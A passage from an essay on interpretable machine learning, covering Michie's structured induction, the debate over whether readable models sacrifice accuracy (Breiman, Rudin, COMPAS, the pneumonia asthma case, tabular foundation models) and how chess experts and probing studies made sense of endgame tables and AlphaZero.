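Structured induction needs a specialist who is available for long periods. Michie had been technical director of a company that built such systems, and its contracts normally specified how many hours a month the client's specialist would provide. Universities had no similar way to obtain experts' time, and he thought this was the main reason machine learning researchers had neglected the method.

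Supplying examples can also be hard work. John Roycroft, an authority on chess endings who spent 18 months at the Turing Institute, later told a critic of the method that he had found having to provide examples "traumatic."

An example from drug design suggests that time spent this way can improve accuracy as well as readability. Researchers in Oxford and London had test results for 55 drugs that block an enzyme in the bacterium *E. coli*, and wanted rules for predicting which of two drugs would work better. They used inductive logic programming, which learns rules about how things are related, such as how one drug compares with another. Under one rule, drug A should work better than drug B if A has a small, polar chemical group with certain bonding properties at position 3 and any group at position 4, while B has nothing at position 5.

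The program produced 59 rules. The researchers picked out the most frequent features and wrote seven consensus rules by hand. Michie reports that these rules were easier to understand and averaged about 85 per cent accuracy in cross-validation, which tests rules on data not used to learn them. Programs working alone reached about 67 per cent, whether they used inductive logic programming, neural networks or regression.

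In this case people got readable rules without giving up accuracy. One likely reason is that the researchers dropped conditions found in only one or two of the 59 rules, which may have reflected accidents of the data. But 55 drugs is a small collection, and the comparison is between people working with a program and programs working alone, so it does not show that readable rules are more accurate when nobody edits them.

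### Systems in industry

Structured induction was used mostly in companies. In 1985 Michie described several systems built with RuleMaster, a programming package based on a language that Muggleton had designed. The table includes these and some later systems.

| System | Size and reported results | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|
| WILLARD, which forecasts severe thunderstorms in the central United States | 30 modules, on average four levels deep, built from about 140 examples; compared favourably with the national forecast centre over a number of cases | Michie |
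| EARL, which diagnoses faults in large electrical transformers | Gave the same diagnosis as the expert it was based on in all 30 test cases | Michie |
| BMT, which Siemens used | 30,000 rules, developed in nine person-years; in full-time use in 1996 | Muggleton and Michie |
| A guide to Swedish value-added tax | More than 150 modules and about 3,000 rules; large reductions in training for tax assessors | Its builder, through Michie |
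| A predictor of whether breast cancer will return within five years | About 80 per cent accuracy from a database of some 180 patients, against 40 per cent for specialists | Its builder, through Michie |

All these figures come from people with a stake in the method. Michie was a director of Intelligent Terminals, a Scottish company that sold RuleMaster. Muggleton had consulted for Radian, the Texas company that sold RuleMaster in the United States. The information about the tax guide and the cancer predictor came from the director of Novacast, the small Swedish firm that built them.

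Some of the results also show less than they seem to. EARL's perfect score means that it imitated its expert well, but the expert could have been wrong. The score also covers only 30 cases, and a system that disagreed with the expert one time in ten would still have about a 4 per cent chance of matching him in all of them. The figure of 40 per cent for cancer specialists is odd, because if the only question was whether the cancer would return, it would mean that they did worse than tossing a coin. Novacast may have scored them in some other way, but Michie's appendix doesn't describe the scoring.

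At 250 working days a year, BMT's 30,000 rules in nine person-years come to about 13 rules a day, compared with the one a day that Shapiro gives for interviews. A rule in one system may be simpler than a rule in another, but the gap is large.

Nobody can keep 30,000 rules in mind. Structured induction applies the human window, Michie's limit on what a person can follow, to each small tree and not to the whole program. This works well for someone who wants to know why the system gave a particular answer, because only a few trees contributed to it. It helps much less with questions about the whole system, such as whether any rules conflict or leave a situation out. A supervisor may follow every decision and still not know what the system would do in an untested emergency.

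### A readable layer above an efficient one

Shapiro's trees sort cases into classes, but most software also has to do other work, such as drawing windows on a screen or calculating dates, often at high speed. Turning all of this into rules people can read would be slow and of little use. In 1996 Muggleton and Michie proposed the duality principle, under which software that interacts with people should have two layers. A procedural layer does the fast, detailed work, and a declarative layer states facts, rules and goals in a form people can read. Users can question the declarative layer, which directs the procedural one, while the program is running.

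Muggleton and Michie wrote the paper with a research programme at British Telecom in mind. They complained that users generally cannot ask a program what an action is for. If the program makes a mistake, it will keep making it, because users have no way to correct it.

Muggleton and Michie's example is an electronic diary. Suppose someone has a meeting every Thursday at four o'clock for eight weeks. A good diary of the time could repeat the entry, but its owner could not tell it to avoid public holidays or a child's birthday. It would also accept two meetings in distant cities at the same hour. In the version they imagine, the declarative layer records who is meeting where and contains a rule that nobody can be in two places at once. The owner clicks on a few dates that are right and a few that are wrong. A learning program then proposes a rule, such as "every Thursday except public holidays",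 and translates it into English for the owner to approve. Ordinary code still handles the display, the mouse and the arithmetic with dates.

Their definition of intelligibility rests on shared concepts, so the diary's "public holiday" must cover the same days as the owner's. If the diary's list comes from another country, the owner can read the rule and still misunderstand what it will do. The owner could also teach the diary about birthdays, and might learn new categories from it.

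The declarative layer includes goals because rules that only copy an expert's actions can fail to achieve the expert's goal. Michie describes a simulation in which the player balances a pole on a moving cart and scores by driving the cart back and forth across the middle of the track. A program that learned a decision tree from an expert's recorded moves balanced the pole more steadily than the expert did. Because there were fewer wobbles to correct, the cart hardly ever crossed the middle. The program scored badly because it had not been given crossing as a goal.

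The benefits of the duality principle depend on the two layers agreeing. Suppose the diary's date arithmetic is wrong, so it enters every Thursday meeting on a Wednesday. An owner who asks about the entry will see the rule "every Thursday except public holidays", which is correct but does not describe what the diary did.

One way to guarantee agreement is to run the readable layer itself. Shapiro's software turned each tree that the expert had approved directly into code, so the trees were a faithful account of how the program reached its verdict. The guarantee did not cover the basic tests, which a programmer had written in C, at an average of about 15 statements each. Someone had typed in the English questions that went with them. One question is whether "a very simple pattern" applies. The code behind it covers a stalemate, a delayed skewer and a perpetual check, and Shapiro prints its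 few lines to show how hard such code is to understand. A chess player who sees "yes" beside this question has to trust the programmer. Shapiro could make up for this by checking every legal position against the table of right answers, but no such table exists for thunderstorms.

If the layers are separate programs, they need some other connection. Muggleton and Michie draw on the computer scientist Tony Hoare's account of specifications, which are precise descriptions of what a program should do. A program satisfies its specification if the specification permits all of the program's observable behavior. Programmers usually put the specification aside once the program works. Muggleton and Michie want to keep it available to users and add information about the program's goals and surroundings.

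Hoare's condition is useful, but it leaves two gaps. First, it concerns only what the program does, not how it does it. The leap-year table from the almanac satisfies the Gregorian rule because it gives the right answer for every year it covers. A user who asks about 2100 could get a correct explanation from the rule, even though the program only looked up an entry. That explanation would not be faithful to how the program worked, but it would still help the user find a wrong entry. Second, a specification may permit too much. A diary that deleted every meeting would obey the rule that nobody can be in two places at once.

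Someone also has to show that the program satisfies the specification. Muggleton and Michie describe the relation they want between the layers but give no procedure for checking it. Testers can compare the leap-year table with the rule for all 300 years. For a larger program, they can either test a sample of cases or try to prove mathematically that the layers agree, which is the aim of formal verification.

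### Bloomfield's objections

Separating the layers also does not ensure that the readable rules are right. Brian Bloomfield of the Open University raised this problem after studying Expert-Ease, a commercial program based on ID3. In *Capturing expertise by rule induction*, published in *The Knowledge Engineering Review*, he asks why experts who cannot explain their decisions should be any better at choosing the right examples and attributes. If every patient in a set of medical records has a different age, a program can separate the sick from the healthy perfectly by age alone, even if age has nothing to do with the disease. A doctor would notice this, but might accept an equally irrelevant attribute that sounded more plausible.

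He tested Expert-Ease on a simple mathematical problem, giving it the coordinates of ten points and saying which lay on the line where x equals y. The obvious rule is to check whether the two coordinates are equal. Expert-Ease could only compare each coordinate with fixed values, so it divided the plane into rectangles and labelled each one "yes" or "no". Its decision tree was right about all ten points, but it would classify any new point by the rectangle it fell in.

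Bloomfield accepted that the method could work in chess endings, where people can check every case. He was more worried about proposals to use it for landing aircraft and controlling nuclear power stations. He advised people to consider the consequences of wrong answers before starting, and to use the method only where deeper knowledge of the subject could support rules that otherwise only looked plausible.

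Bratko and Michie responded in the same issue of the journal with *Some comments on rule induction*, arguing that experience had already shown that experts could supply good examples. They cite a study from the 1970s in which a plant pathologist, Barry Jacobsen, wrote rules for diagnosing 19 soybean diseases. His rules correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of the test cases, while rules that a program had learned from examples correctly diagnosed more than 99 per cent. In his 1985 article Michie adds that there were 307 examples and 376 test cases, and that Jacobsen raised the accuracy of his own rules to 93 per cent. Jacobsen then adopted the machine's rules for his own reference.

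Bratko and Michie were less troubled by the line. They write that no rule can express more than its description language allows, even if a person writes it by hand. If someone adds the attribute "x equals y", the program will find the obvious rule. They also disclose that Michie was a director of the company that supplied Expert-Ease.

Bloomfield, in *More comments on rule induction*, replies that they answered only three of his seven concerns. He denies claiming that handwritten rules were more dependable. He argues that a new attribute may separate two conflicting examples without having any real connection with the subject. To find out whether it does, experts have to think about their reasons, which is the slow work that learning from examples was supposed to avoid. He adds that an interviewer can ask about causes, whereas a program is given only examples of decisions.

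The soybean study is strong evidence that experts can supply adequate examples, at least for diagnosing plants. Jacobsen's decision to use the rules suggests that he could understand them, although Shapiro described their transparency as "reasonable, although not ideal." Bloomfield is right that an expert's approval does not make a rule correct. He also doubted that learned rules describe how experts think, but this matters less for human oversight. A supervisor needs to know what the program does and whether it is right, and can learn this from a rule even if no expert has reasoned that way.

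Michie later described an experiment relevant to the disagreement about the line. The task was to recognise illegal chess positions with a king and rook against a king, and the program was given only six numbers, two coordinates for each piece. Decision trees learned from 700 examples scored no better than 67 per cent, which is what a program would get by always answering "legal". Michie and a colleague, Michael Bain, then added 15 attributes, the differences between every pair of the six numbers. The program could now detect that two pieces were on the same row or column, because the difference between their row or column numbers was zero. Its accuracy rose to about 98 per cent.

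As Bratko and Michie had said, a better description language solved the accuracy problem. But the new attributes came from subtracting every number from every other, and most of the differences don't match anything a chess player would name. Each tree had 40 to 50 nodes, and Michie called the trees bulky and opaque. Inductive logic programming had produced short, clear rules for the same task. These rules were incomplete, and the best set scored 91 per cent, but the program had learned each set from only 100 examples.

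## Whether readable models are less accurate

Michie and Johnston thought designers had to give up some performance to get transparency. The experiment on illegal chess positions could not settle whether they were right, partly because the opaque trees were built from more examples than the readable rules. Later researchers compared readable and opaque models on many more datasets and found that how much accuracy readable models lose depends largely on the kind of data.

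The Statlog project, in which 12 laboratories ran roughly 400 experiments, was an early chance to measure how much accuracy is lost by using readable models. Muggleton and Michie report that methods for learning rules had the best average performance, although statistical methods could beat them on data that suited their assumptions. But Statlog did not measure comprehensibility, and Quinlan's chess tree was already an example of a tree that was accurate but unreadable, so the results could not establish how much accuracy people would lose by choosing a readable model. Muggleton and Michie concluded that people who only want predictions should use whatever predicts best, and people who want to understand the result should use short, exact rules.

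### Breiman's forests

Leo Breiman (2001) argued in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* that accuracy and simplicity conflict. He had helped invent CART, which builds decision trees one question at a time, as ID3 does, and he knew how easily people could understand trees. He once showed a group of Colorado judges a large tree about delays in criminal cases, in which one question singled out a slow district. Afterward he heard one judge tell another that he had always known those people were dragging their feet. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction.

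His alternative was the random forest. A computer grows 50 or 100 trees from the same data, with some randomness in how it builds each one, and the trees vote on every new case. Breiman compared forests with single CART trees on ten datasets, including these:

| Data | Error of a single tree (%) | Error of a forest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 |
| Glass | 30.4 | 22.0 |
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 |
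| Letters | 12.4 | 3.4 |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1 | 6.2 |

On four datasets from the Statlog project, the random forest was more accurate than all 18 of the project's classifiers. Breiman gave it an F for interpretability, because working out why 100 trees voted as they did is extremely laborious. He advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand the result.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She was writing mainly about structured data, meaning tables whose columns stand for things people already understand, such as age or number of past arrests. She argued that simple models are often about as accurate on this kind of data as neural networks or random forests.

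One of her objections is that Breiman tested the wrong trees. CART chooses each question by a rule of thumb and never checks whether a better tree of the same size exists. Rudin (2025) points out in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that a forest that beats CART is only shown to be more accurate than one algorithm's tree, and that another small tree might have done as well as the forest. Computers in 1984 were too slow to search for such a tree, but current programs can often find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes.

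Rudin had also seen readability improve accuracy, as it had with the drug-activity rules. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records going back to the 1890s. On the same data, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent. Power engineers could read the simple models and point out mistakes in the data, and correcting these helped much more than changing the algorithm.

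### Many models with nearly the same error

Rudin's theoretical argument starts from the Rashomon effect, which Breiman himself noticed and named after the film in which four witnesses describe the same incident differently. An analyst who wants an equation that uses five of 30 variables can choose the five in 142,506 ways. Breiman found that many of these equations usually have an error within 1 per cent of the lowest, although they use different variables and so suggest different explanations.

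Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, studied the set of all these good models, the Rashomon set:

R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

F is the collection of models under consideration, L(f) is the error of model f, and f* is the model with the lowest error. The number ε is how much extra error someone is willing to accept. Suppose a bank has five models for predicting which borrowers will default:

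| Model | Error (%) | In the set if ε is 0.5 points | In the set if ε is 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 20.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Neural network | 20.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Sum of one graph per attribute | 20.6 | No | Yes |
| List of four rules | 20.9 | No | Yes |
| Single question about income | 24.0 | No | No |

With 10,000 borrowers, the four rules would make 90 more mistakes than the forest, a difference of 0.9 points. The bank can therefore use the rules if it accepts one extra point of error, but neither of its good readable models qualifies if it accepts only half a point. The mathematics does not determine ε, the extra error allowed, so the bank has to choose it.

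A large Rashomon set makes it more likely that some simple model is accurate. Suppose F contains 100,000 models, of which 1,000 are good and 459 are simple enough to read. If simple models are as likely to be good as any others, the chance that at least one of the 459 is good is about 1 − 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or 99 per cent. If F contains only 10 good models, that chance falls to about 4.5 per cent. Semenova and colleagues do a similar calculation and get 526 simple models instead of 459, because they also allow for bad luck in the sample of data.

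Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that simple models are not really a random selection. They argue, more realistically, that simple models can often approximate complex ones. For example, a function made of a few flat steps can follow a smooth curve quite closely. If the Rashomon set is large enough to include everything close to some good complex model, it will also include that model's simple approximation. But this argument fails if no simple model comes close to any of the good models. There may be millions of good neural networks for recognising dogs in photographs, but no short list of rules about pixels that resembles any of them.

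*Interpretable Machine Learning*, a 2021 survey, reports a rule of thumb for judging the set's size without measuring it. If several different kinds of algorithm perform about equally well, the set is probably large and it is worth searching for a simple model.

### What noise does

These sets are often large for tables of data about people, and *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that noise is an important reason. Noise here means that the recorded facts do not determine the outcome. For example, two prisoners may have identical files, yet one finds a job after release and the other is arrested again.

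A small calculation shows part of the effect. Suppose model A is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and model B in 20 per cent, and a random 20 per cent of the recorded outcomes are then reversed. A now counts as wrong where it was wrong and the record is unchanged, or where it was right and the record is reversed, so its error rate becomes (0.1 × 0.8) + (0.9 × 0.2) = 26 per cent. B's becomes 32 per cent. The gap shrinks from ten percentage points to six, so with an ε of seven points B would now be in the Rashomon set.

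Semenova and colleagues study how analysts react to noise. Noise makes a model's measured error more variable, so a very flexible model tends to fit chance patterns in its training data and then do badly on new cases. An analyst who notices this will switch to a simpler class of models, in which a larger fraction of the models are nearly as good as the best one. They observed this larger fraction in 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions. They also added noise to four real datasets and found that the best depth for a CART tree fell.

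Breiman's results partly fit this account. The forest was barely more accurate than the single tree on the diabetes data, where both were wrong about a quarter of the time, and much more accurate on letters and digits, where there is little doubt about the right answer. The glass data are an exception, because error rates were high but the forest still did much better than the tree.

Noise also depends on what people record. If a hospital starts collecting better measurements, a noisy problem may become more predictable, and a complex model might then be more accurate than a readable one. A readable model can also succeed on a problem without noise. Every position in Shapiro's chess ending has a definite answer, and his nine small trees classified all of them correctly, but he needed an expert to supply the concepts.

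### A short rule list and the COMPAS score

American courts use a commercial score called COMPAS in decisions about bail and parole. It takes more than 130 factors, and its formula is secret. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, looked for a simple public model that could match it, using data from Broward County, Florida. Their program, CORELS, produced this list for predicting whether someone will be arrested again within two years:

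1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

In cross-validation, the rules that CORELS learned were about as accurate as COMPAS. The rules also matched random forests.

Finding the best list is hard because there are so many. With 100 possible conditions, there are 970,200 ways to arrange three of them in order and about nine billion ways to arrange five. CORELS scores each list by its error on the training data plus a penalty for every rule. If the penalty is 0.01, an extra rule must cut the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including.

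CORELS can reject most lists without examining them. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and an error of 0.35, for a total of 0.38. Another list begins with two rules that already misclassify 37 per cent of all the cases. Later rules cannot correct these errors, because they apply only to cases that the first two left undecided. Any list that starts this way will score at least 0.37 + 0.02 = 0.39, so CORELS discards them all. Once it has examined or discarded every list, it has proved that no list scores better than the best one it found. On the datasets that Angelino and colleagues tried, it usually found the best list in seconds and finished the proof within about ten minutes.

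The proof covers only the training data and the conditions that CORELS was given. No known method for rule lists and decision trees is fast in every case, and CORELS could still fail on a larger problem.

The match with random forests is better evidence about performance-only design than the match with COMPAS, because random forests are too complicated to follow. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks people could understand it if its owner published the formula. Matching COMPAS shows that the courts did not need a secret formula to get its accuracy.

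Rudin reports that the short list is about as accurate as COMPAS, with similar rates of wrongly predicting an arrest and wrongly predicting no arrest. The list's advantage is that people can see what to object to. A judge can see from the first rule that a 19-year-old man with no record gets a "yes" because of his age and sex. The list's form also has fewer entries to get wrong. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake, compared with 3 per cent of forms with three.

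### Asthma in the pneumonia data

In the mid-1990s, researchers in the United States tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but another program in the study learned readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true of the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Some of them could have died if a program had used this pattern to send them home.

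The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. They therefore chose logistic regression, a less accurate model that adds up a weighted score for each attribute.

In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to one of the datasets with a better readable model in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The dataset had 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died, and 46 attributes for each. Their model uses a separate graph for each attribute to convert its value, such as the patient's age, into an amount of risk, then adds the amounts. A second version also includes ten charts for pairs of attributes, such as age and cancer. They tested both versions on 4,352 patients kept out of training, and repeated the comparison on a much larger set of patients to predict who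 would return to hospital within 30 days. Each score below is the chance that a model rates a patient who died, or returned, as riskier than one who did not, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| One graph per attribute | 0.854 | 0.780 |
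| Graphs plus charts for pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

Using a readable model sacrificed almost no accuracy here. The readable model with pairs did best on pneumonia and nearly matched boosted trees on readmission. The table omits the neural network from the 1990s, which had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data and so would have scored about 0.86.

The asthma pattern reappeared, this time as a graph that a doctor could flatten or redraw. Caruana and colleagues also saw that chest pain and chronic lung disease appeared to lower the risk, and suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. According to a later conference talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the old neural network had probably also learned the chest pain pattern. Nobody knew at the time, because the rule-learning program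 had not produced a rule about it. A readable model therefore can't be relied on to show everything that an opaque model has learned from the same data.

Correcting the asthma graph would probably make the model's test score slightly worse, because the asthma patients in the test data had received intensive care too. A designer who looked only at the score would leave the dangerous pattern in. When the data differ from the situation in which people will use the model, a model with slightly lower measured accuracy can be the better one. Someone still has to spot the problem. A doctor will find it odd that asthma seems to protect people, but may miss a mistake in an attribute that medicine knows less about.

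### Comparisons since 2025

The strongest opaque models have improved since these studies. Many are now tabular foundation models, neural networks trained in advance on huge numbers of tables, often artificial ones. A user supplies the rows with known outcomes from a new table, and the network predicts the outcomes of the remaining rows without further training. Their main rivals are boosted trees, which add together the predictions of many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

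*TabArena* (2025) ranks methods on 51 datasets with Elo ratings, as in chess. A default random forest is rated 1,000, and a lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss. In 2025 a conventional neural network led one of the *TabArena* rankings with 1,569, and the best boosted trees had 1,532. By the end of October 2026, *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reported 1,676 for its pretrained model, which placed only 11th out of 99.

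Elo ratings count wins but ignore their size, and the margins are modest. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives average scores over 49 datasets of 0.854 for the pretrained model TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees. *TabTune* (2025) puts the usual advantage at two to four percentage points of accuracy. On medical data the advantage can disappear. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), a newer TabPFN and XGBoost each score higher on four of the eight clinical datasets. The largest gap is on intensive care records, where XGBoost scores 0.792 and TabPFN 0.759.

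In 2025 Rudin wrote that complex neural networks had made no progress on many noisy problems "because they can't." The newer results suggest this is too strong, at least as a claim about tabular data in general. However, they compare one kind of opaque model with another, so they do not directly measure how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model.

Direct comparisons are scarcer. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets, but only against one another. They cite an earlier study by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against the trade-off, though that study mainly covered models that add up graphs, like Caruana's. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that such models do worse when the outcome depends on combinations of many attributes, but remain competitive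 on tabular data, especially small datasets.

If a readable model matches boosted trees, as Caruana's did, and a pretrained network beats boosted trees by 2.6 points, the readable model makes about 26 more mistakes than the network in every 1,000 cases. This is a rough estimate because the figures come from different datasets, and the true difference could be zero for one hospital and much larger for another. Whether 26 more mistakes are too many depends on what people could find and correct by reading the model.

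Billa and colleagues did find that methods that search for very small models took much longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax." Michie and Johnston had hoped that cheaper machines would offset the demands of transparency, and they do offset this extra training time.

Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) tried to make the last step of a pretrained network visible without losing accuracy. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, they changed the final layer so that every prediction is a weighted average of the known outcomes. A doctor could then see, for example, that a forecast rests mostly on five earlier patients. The modified network was about as accurate as existing pretrained models on 55 datasets. But the rest of the network still determines which patients count as similar, and the doctor cannot see how.

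These studies also share Statlog's gap. Billa and colleagues judged readability by features such as the size of a tree, because they had no objective way to compare it across different kinds of model. Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai (2020) warn in *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations* that a model's form does little to guarantee that people can understand it. A formula that adds a multiple of blood pressure to a multiple of temperature is short, but the sum means nothing to a doctor. Changing a unit from decimetres to metres can even change which attribute seems to matter most.

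Rudin suggested two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter would ban an opaque model whenever a readable one performs equally well. The milder would make organisations that introduce an opaque model report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. These reports would show how much accuracy a particular system would lose by being readable, which Michie and Johnston's proposed certificates would not. An organisation could still exaggerate the loss by putting little effort into the readable model.

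### Images, speech and language

The case for small models depends on each column of the data meaning something by itself. In Breiman's digit data, each image is a grid of 256 grey dots, and no single dot means much. A single decision tree misread 17.1 per cent of the digits, a random forest 6.2 per cent, and a neural network designed for the task 5.1 per cent. Neural networks have since become far better with photographs, speech and ordinary language, and no small readable model is nearly as accurate in these areas.

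Noise does not help readable models in image recognition either. Rudin points out that if a picture contains a chair, it always contains a chair. A model that recognises more of the detail can therefore keep improving, whereas a model of future arrests soon reaches the limit of what the files can predict. She thinks designers can make some neural networks partly readable without losing accuracy, but the result is still a neural network, too large to fit on a sheet of paper.

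Structured induction starts with an expert naming the properties that matter, which is not always possible. Chess players could name them for Shapiro. Most people can recognise a friend's face or voice immediately, but cannot list what they checked in a form a programmer could use.

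## Understanding a system after it was trained for performance

When nobody can name the concepts a task requires, a designer can still train a program for performance alone and try to find out later how it works. The first counterargument to Michie relies on this interpretation after training. If experts can understand opaque programs by studying them, his weaker claim only describes programs that nobody has studied yet. Michie partly expected this in his example of the chemists and their table of mass spectra.

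His main example is a test case, because chess players kept studying Ken Thompson's table for the endgame of king and queen against king and rook long after two masters failed to beat it in Toronto.

### Walter Browne's second game

In 1977 Ludek Pachman, a grandmaster and endgame authority, wrote that this ending was simple to win for anyone who knew the correct method. ChessBase's *How God plays chess* includes a recollection of a tournament in New Jersey where Thompson's friends challenged top players to win with the queen. The players said it was easy, but they repeatedly failed.

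In the late 1970s Walter Browne, a grandmaster and several times champion of the United States, played the side with the queen against Thompson's machine Belle, which had the whole table in memory. The starting position was among the hardest in the ending, and White needed 31 moves to win it against perfect defence. A player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, so Browne had 19 moves to spare. After 45 moves he was still nine moves from winning, too far to finish within the limit. He studied the ending for a week and tried again from almost the same position with the board turned round. This time he captured the rook on the fiftieth move.

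| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Moves Browne played | 45 | 50 |
| Moves that were not the fastest | 12 | 12 |
| Total delay they caused, in moves | 23 | 19 |
| Average delay per move | 0.51 | 0.38 |

The second game took 31 + 19 = 50 moves, so Browne would have missed the win if he had slipped once more. His week of study helped only a little. The two games were similar for the first 31 moves, and in the second he may have been slightly lucky to reach a repeating pattern that led straight to the win.

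Records of 24 games between masters help explain why experts had thought the ending was easy. Masters had learned it against opponents who did not know how to defend it. The players with the queen chose a slower move about a third of the time, and their mistakes lengthened the win by an average of 0.72 moves per turn. The defenders' mistakes shortened it by 0.83. These errors roughly cancelled out, so the games ended about as quickly as they would have with perfect play on both sides.

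### A method for people

In *Secrets of Pawnless Endings*, John Nunn, an English grandmaster who studied endgame tables closely, gives a winning method that divides the ending into four phases. White first brings up the king and drives the enemy king towards an edge. The defender then tries to hold out with the rook on the fourth rank from that edge, then the third, then the second, and White breaks each defence in turn. Breaking the last one leads to a position that the French master Philidor published in 1777, in which White wins whoever is to move.

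Nunn thinks a strong player can probably work out how to break the second-rank defence during a game, but must already know how to break the third-rank one. The winning move against the third-rank defence takes the queen away from a square where it seems to dominate the board. This leaves the rook without a safe square on its rank, so the defender has to move the king, and the queen can then move round to the other side. According to Nunn, a player needs to know how to win only two positions of this type.

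A method this short can work because White does not have to match the table's moves. In most winning positions, only one move is the fastest, but about 15 to 25 moves keep the win. A person needs to find one of those each turn and make enough progress to finish within 50 moves. Chess writers deliberately recommend some lines that are slower than the table's because they follow a system people can remember.

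Nunn's phases therefore explain how to win the ending, but not why the table ranks one move above another. John Roycroft, the endgame authority from the Turing Institute, used a diagram called a depth chart that shows the difference. It keeps three pieces fixed and gives, for every square, the number of moves the defender could hold out if the queen stood there. Some of the pattern makes sense, such as the generally much lower numbers where the queen gives check. But most of the numbers look random, and the only explanation for many of them seems to be a large part of the search tree. This supports the suspicion that some of the table's moves have no short explanation.

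Having a method also does not guarantee success. In 2006 the grandmaster Alexander Morozevich had the queen against Dmitry Jakovenko but missed a win near the end, and Jakovenko forced stalemate with a series of rook sacrifices. *A Database as a Second*, an article about another ending, reports that the tables had left grandmaster play largely unaffected, but describes an exception from the 1992 Linares tournament. Jan Timman and Jonathan Speelman had adjourned a game, to be finished later, in a position that could lead to two bishops against a knight. Timman prepared with published computer analysis of that ending and won.

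Timman had a particular position to prepare for and a strong reason to do the work. Nunn had the patience to reduce millions of answers to a few phases. Most grandmasters could consult the same answers but learned little from them, so an opaque program can be available for study for years without experts understanding it.

Nunn's sort of understanding could be very useful to a supervisor, though. A player who knows the phases can watch the table play White and tell whether it is making progress. If a faulty entry let the rook escape from the second rank to the fourth, the player would probably see that something had gone wrong. They still could not explain why the queen had gone to one good square rather than another.

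### Chess concepts inside AlphaZero

Thompson's table contains only answers, so any concepts have to come from the reader. Researchers can learn more from a neural network because they can record the calculations that lead to its answer. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. Given a position, its network estimates who will win and suggests promising moves, and a separate search uses these outputs to look ahead.

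Muggleton and Michie's condition for intelligibility was that a machine's concepts should match some of its user's. Nobody had designed AlphaZero to meet this condition. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, tested whether it did so anyway.

The researchers used a technique called probing. AlphaZero's network passes each position through 20 layers, and each layer produces 16,384 numbers called activations. The researchers chose a chess concept that a computer can calculate directly, such as whether a player still has both bishops or how freely the pieces can move. They ran up to 100,000 positions from human games through the network and recorded the activations at one layer. Then they fitted a simple formula, the probe, which predicts the concept by multiplying each activation by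 a weight and adding up the results. A penalty pushed most of the weights to zero, so the probe used only a minority of the activations. They tested the probe on positions they had not used to fit it. They repeated this for every layer and for many stages of training, using concepts from the conventional chess program Stockfish and 116 of their own, including forks and pins.

For a concept with a numerical score, they measured success by

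r² = 1 − (sum of the probe's squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average).

Suppose three positions have mobility scores of 2, 4 and 6, and the probe predicts 3, 4 and 5. The squared errors add up to 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. The squared differences from the average score of 4 add up to 4 + 0 + 4 = 8. That gives r² = 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. A perfect probe would score 1, and one that always guessed the average would score 0.

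A formula with 16,384 activations to choose from might seem to detect almost anything, so McGrath and colleagues also trained probes to predict random numbers instead of a concept, as a control. To see what the network contributed, they trained other probes on the raw chess position. They could predict many concepts more accurately from the inner layers than from the raw position. The layers cannot add information about the position, but AlphaZero's had rearranged it so that a simple formula could calculate familiar chess concepts, though usually not with a complete match.

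The study also examined how well these concepts predicted the network's estimate of who would win. Early in training, the estimate depended mainly on which side had more pieces, and king safety and mobility became important only later. A second training run developed in much the same way.

These results suggest that a program built for performance can still have something in common with its users. AlphaZero's training rewarded only winning, yet it ended up with something close to many of the concepts that chess players use. But as McGrath and colleagues point out, a probe detects only correlation. It might find piece mobility in the activations even if the network never uses mobility to choose a move. Probing also finds only concepts that somebody thought to look for, and this study left out the search that AlphaZero uses in real games.

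### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

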